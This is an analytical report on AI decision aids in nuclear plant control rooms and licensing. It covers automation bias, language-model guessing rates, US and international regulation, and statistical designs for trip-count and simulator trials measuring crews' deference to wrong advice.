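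With only 59 events, a standard test cannot rule out chance for an odds ratio of that size, however the events divide (p is at least about 0.10). Xiao and colleagues say they did not set out to estimate a causal effect for plants in general. Event reports also leave out the thousands of times staff used the same screens without trouble, so they can't be used to calculate an error probability per task. The researchers did not compare staff who received correct advice from an aid with staff who received wrong advice. Still, their results suggest that an aid's display could cause errors even when its advice is correct.

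Bye argues that analysts can keep their existing methods. Most modern ones start from the person's role, and a supervisor who approves a machine's diagnosis has much the same role whether the machine uses AI or programmed rules. That seems right for the model's structure. But an analyst still needs the probability of human error when the advice is wrong, and no experiment with licensed crews has measured it.

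### How often language models guess

For aids that use language models, published tests provide some evidence about *r*. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures how often a model guesses when it does not know a fact. In its autumn 2026 tests, this rate differed widely among leading models.

A guessing rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model fails to answer correctly, not among all questions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two models each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly. On the other 20, the first guesses 60 per cent of the time and gives 12 wrong answers, while the second guesses 5 per cent of the time and gives one. The first is therefore right in 87 per cent of the answers it gives, and the second in 99 per cent. With the invented error values above, the first barely passes the simple break-even point of 0.86 and fails the stricter one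 of 0.98, while the second passes both. The second does better only because it more often declines to answer, which leaves the staff to find the answer as they would have done without it.

A plant can't use the firm's rates directly. The firm's questions test general knowledge, whereas a document assistant searches the plant's own library. Searching should reduce guessing but adds the risk of retrieving the wrong passage. The supplier may also update the underlying model, which could change *r*. A buyer would need to test each version on questions from the plant, including some that the library can't answer.

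Bye writes that a system that is right 94 per cent of the time may please its developer but falls far short of what nuclear process control needs, which is a failure rate of around one in a million. That standard is right for a system that must work by itself. It is too strict for an aid that advises a crew, because the crew's own error probabilities range from about one in a thousand to one in ten, and the aid only has to improve on those. The one-in-a-million standard applies once the plant's safety depends on the aid being right.

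### Claiming nothing for the AI

A plant can avoid that dependence by basing its safety case entirely on conventional systems. Bye describes arrangements in which older equipment works in parallel with the AI and supports the safety claim. In the risk model, the plant keeps the crew's error probability at its unaided value and takes no credit for any improvement from the aid. This is the sensible choice for most AI aids in late 2026, because nobody has measured the values needed to justify a credit.

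Giving an aid no credit still assumes that it does no harm. In the unfamiliar events of the earlier example, the crew's error probability was 0.41 with the aid and 0.30 without it, so a model that used the unaided value would understate the risk. The plant therefore has to show that wrong advice cannot defeat the conventional protection. An automatic trip on low water level meets this test if nobody can block it on the aid's advice. Emergency cooling fails the test if operators can turn it down, as the crew did at Three Mile Island.

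The same caution can apply to software outside the control room. Bye distinguishes between uses inside and outside the control loop, which includes the operators and everything else that directly affects the plant in real time. Outside the loop, engineers have more time to check an answer, and he sees no regulatory concern in using language models to search past events. But if the plant connects that search tool to a system that advises operators during a disturbance, the tool becomes part of the loop, and Bye would apply the same requirements as for any other control-room aid.

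### What regulators ask for in late 2026

American documents on the subject have become harder to search for. Under an executive order of 29 September 2026, the NRC is replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, in its communications. The NRC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that the new term covers the same technologies.

The NRC has no separate licence for an AI aid and relies mainly on general rules. In October 2024 it completed a review of its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides. According to the NRC page on the review, last updated on 5 November 2026, the framework is generally sufficient for AI, but some areas could need clarification. Nuclear Engineering International lists training and human factors engineering among the gaps.

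The main guidance for control rooms is NUREG-0711, last revised in 2012, which NRC staff use to review an applicant's human factors work. According to Stein's summary, the applicant must justify which tasks it automates, assess the monitoring this leaves to operators, and demonstrate that operators can take over when the automation fails. These requirements suit an AI aid well, except that noticing wrong advice is a different skill from taking over after a failure. A reviewer could ask the applicant to demonstrate that operators can do both.

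A utility that wants to add an aid to an operating plant must also consider the rule on plant changes, 10 CFR 50.59. The utility needs the NRC's approval before making a change that would cause a "more than minimal increase" in the likelihood of an accident or of a safety equipment failure. The rule covers the plant and procedures as described in the plant's safety analysis report, so it may not apply to a document assistant in an engineering office.

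In July 2026, the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* proposed letting utilities use risk calculations to show that an increase in risk is minimal. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that the calculation could include core damage frequency, alongside safety margins and defence in depth (the use of several independent layers of protection). Public comments closed on 31 August, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026). The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said in July that he aimed to have the commissioners review a final rule around the end of the year or early in 2027.

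The change would make human error probabilities more important. A utility could estimate that an aid lowers a crew's error probability from 0.10 to 0.05, calculate that the risk falls, and install the aid without asking the NRC first. If the crew defers to the aid and the true probability is 0.15, the aid raises the risk instead. The NRC says the new calculations would supplement the existing safety analysis, not replace it. Its inspectors can examine a utility's evaluation afterwards, and they would need to ask how the utility arrived at 0.05. Risk assessment also matters more in Part 53, the new rules for advanced reactors, which the commissioners approved in March 2026. Campbell (2026), in *Navigating Nuclear*, describes risk assessment as central to those rules and largely complementary in the older ones.

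International guidance is less specific. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*, a joint paper of principles from the American, British and Canadian regulators (September 2024), concludes that standards specific to nuclear AI are unlikely soon and that existing nuclear standards are the place to start. Dennis, an NRC official, made the same point in Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025). The International Atomic Energy Agency's 2025 guidance covers human factors and explanations, and recommends stricter treatment for riskier uses. None of these documents gives a value of *r* that an aid must reach.

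Sweden's regulator commissioned *Application of artificial intelligence technologies and machine learning for nuclear power plants* (Håkansson and Blackett, 2025), a review that found no clear route to a licence for AI, especially in safety-critical uses. The review also reported that the British regulator planned new guidance for its inspectors within twelve months. The Swedish regulator decided that, in the short term, it only needed to follow developments.

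Regulators have begun to practise on mock safety cases. The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency brought together specialists to write one for AI that monitors a plant in real time, according to Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026). A mock case can expose missing evidence before a utility has money at stake, but it does not authorize any plant to use such a system.

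The European Union's AI Act probably applies to some of these aids. It treats AI as high-risk if the supplier intends it as a safety component in running certain critical infrastructure, including the electricity supply. A control-room aid that helps protect the reactor seems to qualify, but a tool for searching old reports probably does not. A plant that claimed safety credit for an aid would struggle to argue that the aid was not a safety component. Suppliers must design high-risk systems for human oversight, and the Act names automation bias as something the people overseeing them should be aware of. Bye asks how anyone could tell when a plant has met the oversight requirement, and whether people can oversee a system they don't understand. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed a postponement in November 2025, so a buyer should confirm the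 current date.

### AI in the licensing documents

All these procedures rely on competent people to write the safety analysis and on others to check it. Utilities and reactor developers now use language models for some of the writing. Heidy Khlaaf and Sofia Guerra object to this in the AI Now Institute report *Fission for Algorithms*. The institute's *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* goes further, calling on the federal government to prohibit generative AI in permitting. It cites high rates of inaccurate and invented answers and a tendency to overgeneralise scientific findings, and argues that even a tiny error could undermine a safety threshold.

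Both researchers support nuclear power. In AI Now Institute's *Power Companies Are Using AI to Build Nuclear Power Plants*, Guerra says it is safe because people spend a lot of time on licensing and on learning from what has gone wrong. On this view, slow drafting helps keep plants safe. An engineer who has to write out why a pump will survive an earthquake may discover that it won't, but may miss the problem when editing a fluent draft.

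In July 2026, the NRC proposed dropping the principle that radiation doses should be as low as reasonably achievable. Guerra and Khlaaf had warned in 2025 that abandoning it without a proven alternative could distort estimates of the harm from an accident and so lead to weaker plant designs. NRC officials say that the principle has led to excessive caution at very low doses and that the existing dose limits would remain. The dispute affects decision aids indirectly, because a lower estimate of harm makes any given operator error look more acceptable.

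Developers answer criticism of AI drafting by pointing out that a person still decides. Axios' *Microsoft, Google and others seek to flip the nuclear-AI script* (2025) quotes one saying that it is "really up to the human". Supporters can add that engineers make drafting errors too, and that software can check thousands of cross-references without getting tired. The case for a complete ban also needs error rates from actual licensing work. Some of the evidence behind it dates from 2024, and models differ widely in how often they guess, so a general warning about inaccurate models doesn't show whether a particular tool makes documents worse. But the appeal to human control is no stronger, because it depends on the person noticing the errors.

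### When the reviewers also defer

Adam Stein of the Breakthrough Institute, which supports nuclear power, doubts that assumption even for the regulator's own staff. He asks whether anyone will catch the AI's errors. The NRC introduced its first internal AI tool, SimplifAI, in 2025. In a presentation, the agency listed acceptance reviews, licensing and inspections among the areas where it planned to expand AI in 2026.

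Unlike a control-room crew, reviewers may have months to read an application, several people look at it in turn, and they must write down their reasons. Stein accepts that this helps, but he worries that over months of correct summaries, reviewers will come to treat the lack of a warning from the AI as evidence that nothing is wrong. Their written reasons may then repeat the software's. In medical studies he cites, clinicians changed a correct answer to a wrong one after automated advice in 6 to 11 per cent of cases. He concedes that there is little direct evidence from nuclear regulators, because they have only recently begun to work this way.

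Shared failures can also occur when a regulator uses AI to screen applications. Suppose an application contains 20 significant errors, of which unaided reviewers would find 16 and an AI screening tool would flag 18. The tool looks like an improvement. Now suppose the applicant runs its next draft through a similar model and corrects everything the model flags. The application still reaches the regulator with 20 errors, but they are the kind such models miss, so the screening tool flags only four. Reviewers who check only what the tool flags will find at most four errors, though they might have found 16 by reading the application themselves.

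Stein proposes safeguards rather than a ban. The NRC has human factors guidance for judging other organisations' automation, and he wants the agency to apply the same discipline to itself. A qualified reviewer would form a view on conclusions that matter to safety before seeing the AI's output. The agency would also track how often staff accept the AI's findings unchanged, and occasionally insert deliberate errors to see whether staff catch them. He would limit the independent review to cases where an undetected error would be serious enough to justify the extra work, which answers the objection that checking everything would cancel the time saved.

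This depends on having reviewers who can do the work without the software. The NRC has been losing staff, and the White House's 2027 budget proposal would cut nearly 200 more full-time posts. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* quotes NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell telling Congress in May 2026 that those who had left were "the very senior, most experienced folks". Losing staff gives the NRC more reason to use AI to get through applications, and leaves it with fewer people who could tell when a utility has underestimated the error probability for an aided crew.

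## Designing trials that would measure the effect

Any estimate of how often aided crews fail, including when the aid is wrong, is guesswork until someone measures it. Trips happen too rarely for trip records to provide an answer soon. A simulator trial with licensed crews could measure deference within a few years, and plants could start collecting some of the data now.

### Why trip counts answer slowly

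Suppose half of the 94 US reactors get an aid, the other half do without, and the aid really does cut trips by 20 per cent. Rare, independent events such as trips roughly follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance of a count equals its expected value. Statisticians compare two such rates through the logarithm of their ratio:

variance of log rate ratio ≈ 1/*A* + 1/*B*

Here *A* is the expected number of trips in the comparison group and *B* the number in the aided group. If both groups run for the same time, *B* is 0.8*A* and the variance is 2.25/*A*. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the fall at the 5 per cent significance level, the log ratio must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors from zero. The logarithm of 0.8 is −0.223, so:

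*A* = 2.25 × (2.80 ÷ 0.223)² ≈ 355

At the recent rate of 0.44 trips per reactor-year, each group of 47 reactors would need about 17 years, or 800 reactor-years, to accumulate 355 trips. The time needed depends heavily on how well the aid works.

| True fall in trips | Trips in comparison group | Reactor-years per group | Years with 47 reactors per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 49 | 111 | 2.4 |
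| 35% | 107 | 244 | 5 |
| 20% | 355 | 806 | 17 |
| 15.5% | 604 | 1,373 | 29 |

The last row is the ceiling from the earlier invented example. If aids halved the trip rate, as some advertising might lead buyers to hope, fleet data could show the effect in under three years. A more believable effect would take decades to detect, and longer still if trips became rarer for other reasons. If the lower trip rate that NukeWorker has recorded in 2026 became normal, detecting a 20 per cent fall would take about 32 years.

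Counting more kinds of event would shorten a trial somewhat. At the ratio of trips to forced outages in NukeWorker's list for autumn 2025 (22 to 38), a trial that counted all forced outages would need about 10 years instead of 17, but it would show no benefit from an aid that turned trips into orderly shutdowns. Counting only trips caused by equipment failure can also help. In the earlier example, equipment failure causes 60 per cent of trips, and the aid prevents about 22 per cent of those but few of the others. A trial that counted only equipment trips would need about 280 of them in the comparison group, which would take about 23 years instead of 29. Whoever sorted the trips by cause would have to do so without knowing which plants had the aid.

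All these figures are probably too low. Some plants trip more than others, and reactors on one site share staff and training, so real counts vary more than the Poisson formula allows. Idaho National Laboratory's *Initiating Events*, which covers every unexpected trip during power operation, analyses differences between plants as well as trends over time. Trial designers could use it to estimate the extra variation.

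### What else could change the trip rate

Simply comparing trips before and after a plant buys an aid would mislead even with decades of data, partly because the record is improving anyway. Idaho National Laboratory's *Initiating Event Rates* (2023) was the third annual update in a row to find a clear fall in losses of outside power, in this case over 2013–2022 (p = 0.002). Software that monitors pump bearings cannot have caused that fall. If trips fall by 3 per cent a year for unrelated reasons, comparing the five years before an aid with the five years after it would show a 14 per cent reduction even if the aid did nothing.

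Plants often install other new equipment along with the aid. During the same outage, a plant may add sensors, replace an old control system or overhaul its pumps. Liu and Ma (2026), in *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability*, describe digital controls as improving reliability and monitoring but also introducing new problems, so these changes could make the aid look better or worse than it is. One solution is to fit the same sensors at every plant and switch on the aid's warnings at only some of them.

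Managers may also buy an aid after a bad year. At 0.44 trips per reactor-year, about seven of the 94 reactors would have two or more trips in any one year by chance alone. Those seven would have at least 14 trips in total, but if their underlying rate is average, they would have about three the next year. A supplier who sold an aid to all seven could truthfully report that trips fell by more than three-quarters, even if the aid had no effect.

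If well-run plants adopt aids first, comparing them with other plants could make the aids look more effective than they are. Most US plants have already accepted AI tools for documents, so a comparison with plants that use no AI is becoming impossible. The best remaining opportunity is to study diagnostic and monitoring aids that few plants have installed.

### A staggered rollout

A company that owns many plants could introduce an aid in stages and draw lots for the order. Suppose it owns 12 plants with 21 reactors, as Constellation does. All 12 run without the aid for six months. Three then start using it, and three more follow every six months until all have it, so the trial lasts two and a half years. Within each half-year, analysts compare the plants that have the aid with those still waiting.

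The company should draw lots to decide which plants get the aid first, so that managers can't favor plants that have just had a bad year. The lots should be for whole plants, because engineers who serve two reactors on one site can't easily ignore a warning meant for only one of them. Both sets of plants go through the same six months, so an industry-wide trend affects them equally. Every plant eventually gets the aid, so managers are more likely to accept this design than one with a permanent comparison group.

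It doesn't solve the shortage of trips. Twenty-one reactors would have about 23 trips in two and a half years, while detecting a 20 per cent fall takes about 640 across both groups. The company therefore needs outcomes that happen more often, such as:

- the share of equipment faults that staff find before an alarm or a breakdown
- unplanned power reductions
- hours spent opening up machines that turn out to be healthy
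- faults that the aid had classified as harmless

A trial should choose and define one main outcome, and name the people who will judge it, before the first plant switches on the aid. An analyst who tests 20 unrelated outcomes at the 5 per cent level has a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one false effect, even if the aid does nothing.

Randomizing the order in which plants receive the aid would still leave some problems. If each plant gets new pumps on the same day as the aid, the trial can't separate their effects. Engineers at a shared monitoring centre may apply what they learn from the aid to plants that don't have it yet. The last plants to start would use the aid for only six months, which is too short for complacency to develop. The rollout would also provide little evidence about wrong advice, because a decent aid seldom gives it and nobody can responsibly insert a false diagnosis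 in a running control room.

### The missing simulator trial

Researchers can deliberately give crews wrong advice in a simulator. The trial would put licensed crews in a full-scope simulator with the cracked steam generator tube from the earlier example. Researchers would randomly assign some crews to work with the aid switched off, some to receive the correct diagnosis from it, and some to receive a wrong diagnosis of a fault in the letdown line while the condenser exhaust monitor indicated the tube.

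The main outcome would be whether the crew identifies the tube leak within 35 minutes. A time limit is better than waiting for the pressuriser level to reach the trip point, because shutting the letdown line would steady the level. The wrong diagnoses should be ones the aid has produced in testing, since crews would easily reject crude, invented ones. Separate runs in which the aid shows nothing wrong would measure errors of omission.

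The trial needs crews who have no aid to separate the harm of wrong advice from the loss of correct advice, which the mammography experiment could not do. Including them also lets the trial estimate all three error probabilities in the break-even formula.

Suppose crews miss the fault 10 per cent of the time unaided and 30 per cent of the time with wrong advice. If each crew does one run, the number of crews in each group for 80 per cent power at the 5 per cent level is:

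*n* = (1.96 × √(2 × 0.2 × 0.8) + 0.84 × √(0.1 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.7))² ÷ 0.2² ≈ 62

The 0.2 inside the first square root is the average of the two miss rates, and the 0.2 at the end is the difference between them. Three groups require 186 crews, which is every crew at 37 plants if each plant has five. The Halden experiment with the stuck valve had eight crews in total.

The benefit of correct advice would be much harder to detect. Detecting a fall in missed faults from 10 to 5 per cent requires about 435 crews per group, so a trial large enough to reveal serious harm could easily show no significant benefit from a useful aid.

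Testing each crew on several faults reduces the number of crews needed. The size of the reduction depends on the correlation, *ρ*, between a crew's results on different faults. If *ρ* is 0, a crew's result on one fault doesn't help predict its result on the next, while if *ρ* is 1, a second test adds no information. With *m* runs per crew, each group needs 62 × (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*) ÷ *m* crews.

| Runs per crew | *ρ* = 0 | *ρ* = 0.2 | *ρ* = 0.5 |
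|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | 62 | 62 |
| 2 | 31 | 38 | 47 |
| 4 | 16 | 25 | 39 |
| 6 | 11 | 21 | 37 |

The trial needs even fewer crews if every crew works under all three conditions, with different faults in each, because analysts can then compare each crew with itself. With two faults per condition and a correlation of 0.2, about 25 crews would be enough for the whole trial, provided wrong advice affects them all to a similar degree.

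Those crews would receive correct advice twice and wrong advice twice, so they would soon learn to distrust the aid. To keep it right 90 per cent of the time, researchers would have to mix the two wrong diagnoses with 18 correct ones. That many would not fit into one visit but would be feasible over a year or more of regular training. Even then, a crew that discovers the first error will probably be more careful afterwards. Researchers should therefore report each crew's first encounter with wrong advice separately, although that analysis loses the benefit of repeated runs.

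Some of the runs should take place after months of ordinary use, so researchers could test some crews in the first weeks after the plant installs the aid and others a year later. If the share of crews that miss the fault when the aid gives wrong advice rises from 30 to 50 per cent over that year, detecting the rise takes about 93 crews per group with one run each, or fewer if the same crews are tested both times. Runs with the aid off at both times would show whether crews were also losing the ability to diagnose faults unaided.

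### Two existing experiments as models

The NRC already has a laboratory for this kind of work, the Human Performance Test Facility. Hughes, D'Agostino and colleagues (2023), in *Systematic Human Performance Data Collection Using Nuclear Power Plant Simulator*, explain that operating crews are expensive and hard to recruit even when the simulator is cheap. The agency therefore worked with the University of Central Florida to train students as reactor operators on simplified panels. A later experiment used former licensed operators, with a researcher playing the supervisor to keep the runs similar. Having a researcher in that role is a good way to compare displays, but in a trial of deference it would remove the person whose judgement matters most, since a real supervisor may dismiss a crew member's correct suspicion.

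One experiment at the facility comes close to planting errors. In *Effects of Automation Level and Task Demands on Workload, Performance, and Trust*, Watkins, Grasso and colleagues had 31 students with no plant experience work through 45 steps with automation that was wrong on six of them. The students knew the automation was highly reliable but not perfect. They also had to watch 12 gauges and acknowledge any that fell below 20 per cent. They caught only 58 per cent of the drops, though they rated their workload at about 17 out of 100 and so evidently had time to look.

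The experiment also shows how easily a measure of deference can go wrong. Watkins and colleagues define dependence as the share of steps on which a student followed the automation. But for the tasks of checking instruments and changing power, their formula also counts the wrong outputs that students correctly rejected. A student who accepted all the good advice and caught every error would score 100 per cent for dependence. On those tasks the dependence scores are identical to the accuracy scores, so they don't measure deference. A trial should instead report how often people accept correct advice and, separately, how often they accept wrong advice. Questionnaires can't replace these figures, because the students' stated trust was only weakly related to what they did.

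The other model for a trial comes from the electricity grid. Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022), in *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, tested an early aid called ACAT in a replica control room at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. ACAT suggests how to keep the grid within its limits after the loss of a line or a transformer. The single participant worked through seven scenarios, each with and without the aid, and never saw the same scenario twice in a day.

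In a power-grid test, one participant often avoided the aid. It identified places on the grid by number, while operators know substations by name, and it was too quick to recommend cutting off customers. He said that interpreting its advice took longer than solving the problem himself. In one scenario he took 918 seconds with the aid, compared with 468 on his first attempt without it. His solution with the aid disturbed the grid less, but his trust in it stayed low. A nuclear trial should therefore also count how often staff reject good advice, because the aid can't help prevent incidents if they ignore it.

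Wenskovitch and colleagues studied only one participant, who got faster with practice, so their results can't show whether ACAT works. They also planted no wrong advice, but their method is still worth copying. They recorded the participant's actions on two consoles, one for trying out solutions and one for carrying them out, so the logs could show what he tested before he acted as well as what he finally did. They also measured his heart rate, which suggested that the aid made several scenarios more demanding, although his own workload ratings hardly changed. In a nuclear simulator, similar logs could show which instruments a crew consulted between receiving a diagnosis and acting on it.

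### What plants could record now

Most aids could log what they advised, whether anyone accepted the advice and how long the decision took. An acceptance rate alone is weak evidence of undue deference, because staff should accept good advice. Suppose an aid gives 1,000 pieces of advice in a year and staff accept 970. The aid could be excellent, or the staff could be careless. An engineer later reviews every case and finds that 20 pieces were wrong, of which staff had accepted 14. Staff followed 70 per cent of the wrong advice, though with only 20 cases the true share could be anywhere from about 46 to 88 per cent. The reviewer has to examine accepted advice as carefully as rejected advice to avoid missing most of the errors.

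Planting errors in routine training would supply cases faster, and the NRC already has software that could record the results, the Scenario Authoring, Characterization and Debriefing Application (SACADA). Instructors use it to write simulator exercises and record how crews perform. The South Texas Project has used it since 2012, and the NRC's *Want to Improve Simulator Training?* lists better debriefings and quicker scenario writing among the benefits the plant has found. Each record covers one task, such as starting a cooling pump by hand before a diesel generator trips.

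SACADA's format suits the problem well. Each row of the data the NRC has published lists a set of conditions, the number of unsatisfactory performances and the number of attempts. Adding a column for the aid's advice (none, correct or wrong) would turn ordinary training records into evidence about deference. Under the same assumptions as for the 25-crew trial, five utilities with five crews each would have enough runs after about two years to detect a rise from 10 to 30 per cent, if every crew met one fault without the aid and one with a wrong diagnosis from it each year.

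Persuading five utilities to take part may be harder than working out the statistics. The NRC's *Final Supporting Statement for Collection of Operator Simulator Training Data*, which supported an extension approved in January 2021, lowered the expected number of participants from 15 to five. Arizona Public Service, a utility, objected that preparing and reviewing the data would be a burden and that inspectors might use the data. The NRC answered that it does not use the data in inspections, and it promises no enforcement action over non-wilful violations found in the data. A trial that gives crews wrong advice would need at least that protection, because a utility has little reason to document that its crews followed a false diagnosis if the regulator may use the record against them.

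In *Rancor-HUNTER*, Ulrich, Boring and colleagues (2025) write that US utilities have long been reluctant to record human failures in detail, let alone share them, and that the SACADA database has not produced as much data as researchers need. Their alternative is a simplified simulator that people can learn in half an hour, with scenarios of five to ten minutes and automatic logging. Researchers could use it to screen many versions of a display cheaply before licensed crews tried the best two or three. South Korean researchers have extended a comparable database to combine video, plant readings and operators' actions from simulators.

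Near misses are another source of data, if plants define them broadly. The NRC tracks accident precursors, but there are only about seven a year across the fleet, so detecting even a halving would take about 13 years. A plant could instead count how often someone catches a wrong diagnosis before acting on it, or an ordinary alarm reveals a fault that the aid missed. A rise in that count may mean that the aid is getting worse or that staff are checking more. Planted errors help to distinguish the two because the number of errors is known.

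When something goes wrong, the event report should record which version of the aid was running, what it displayed, who saw it, what they did and which other evidence was available. The plant should save the display automatically, because people misremember what they saw, as the pilots in the false fire-warning experiment did. Before installing an aid, a plant should also time its crews on a set of simulated faults, because it can't measure that baseline once they are used to the aid.

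### Who holds the data

| Data | Holder | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| Trips at each plant | Utilities, which report to the NRC every quarter | Rates for each plant |
| Details of reported events | NRC and Idaho National Laboratory | Counts and trends by type of event |
| Crew performance in simulators | Utilities, and the NRC where they share it | Pooled counts up to March 2019 |
| Logs of an aid's advice | Utilities and suppliers | Apparently nothing |

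The trip rates are per 7,000 hours of reactor operation, which is fairer than a rate per calendar year because a reactor that is shut for refuelling can't trip. The NRC checks the utilities' figures through inspections. Using its list of reactors as a denominator can overcount those in operation. Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report* counts 95 under oversight, including Palisades, which had not yet restarted.

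The public record may soon lose its separate indicator for trips with complications. *Reactor Oversight Process Whitepaper* (Riti, 2026), written for the Nuclear Energy Institute, proposes dropping it. Riti argues that the main indicator already counts every trip, that inspectors follow up each trip, and that half of the industry's queries about indicators since 2022 concerned the complications indicator. Complicated trips are too rare to measure an aid's effect, so a trial would lose little statistically. But they carry more risk than ordinary trips, and without the indicator researchers would have to find them in individual event reports.

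Those reports are the main source for the event data that Idaho National Laboratory codes for the NRC, according to St. Germain's *NRC Reactor Operating Experience Data*. If a report doesn't mention the aid, the coders can't add it later. The NRC publishes simulator results pooled across plants and protects confidential information. This makes it easier for utilities to take part but prevents outsiders from comparing plants with and without an aid.

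The logs would be the most direct evidence of deference in daily work, but the companies that own them have commercial reasons to keep them private. Before buying a system, a utility could negotiate a contract that requires the supplier to keep every piece of advice with its software version, lets the utility give the logs to an independent analyst, and allows publication of the results whether or not they favour the product.
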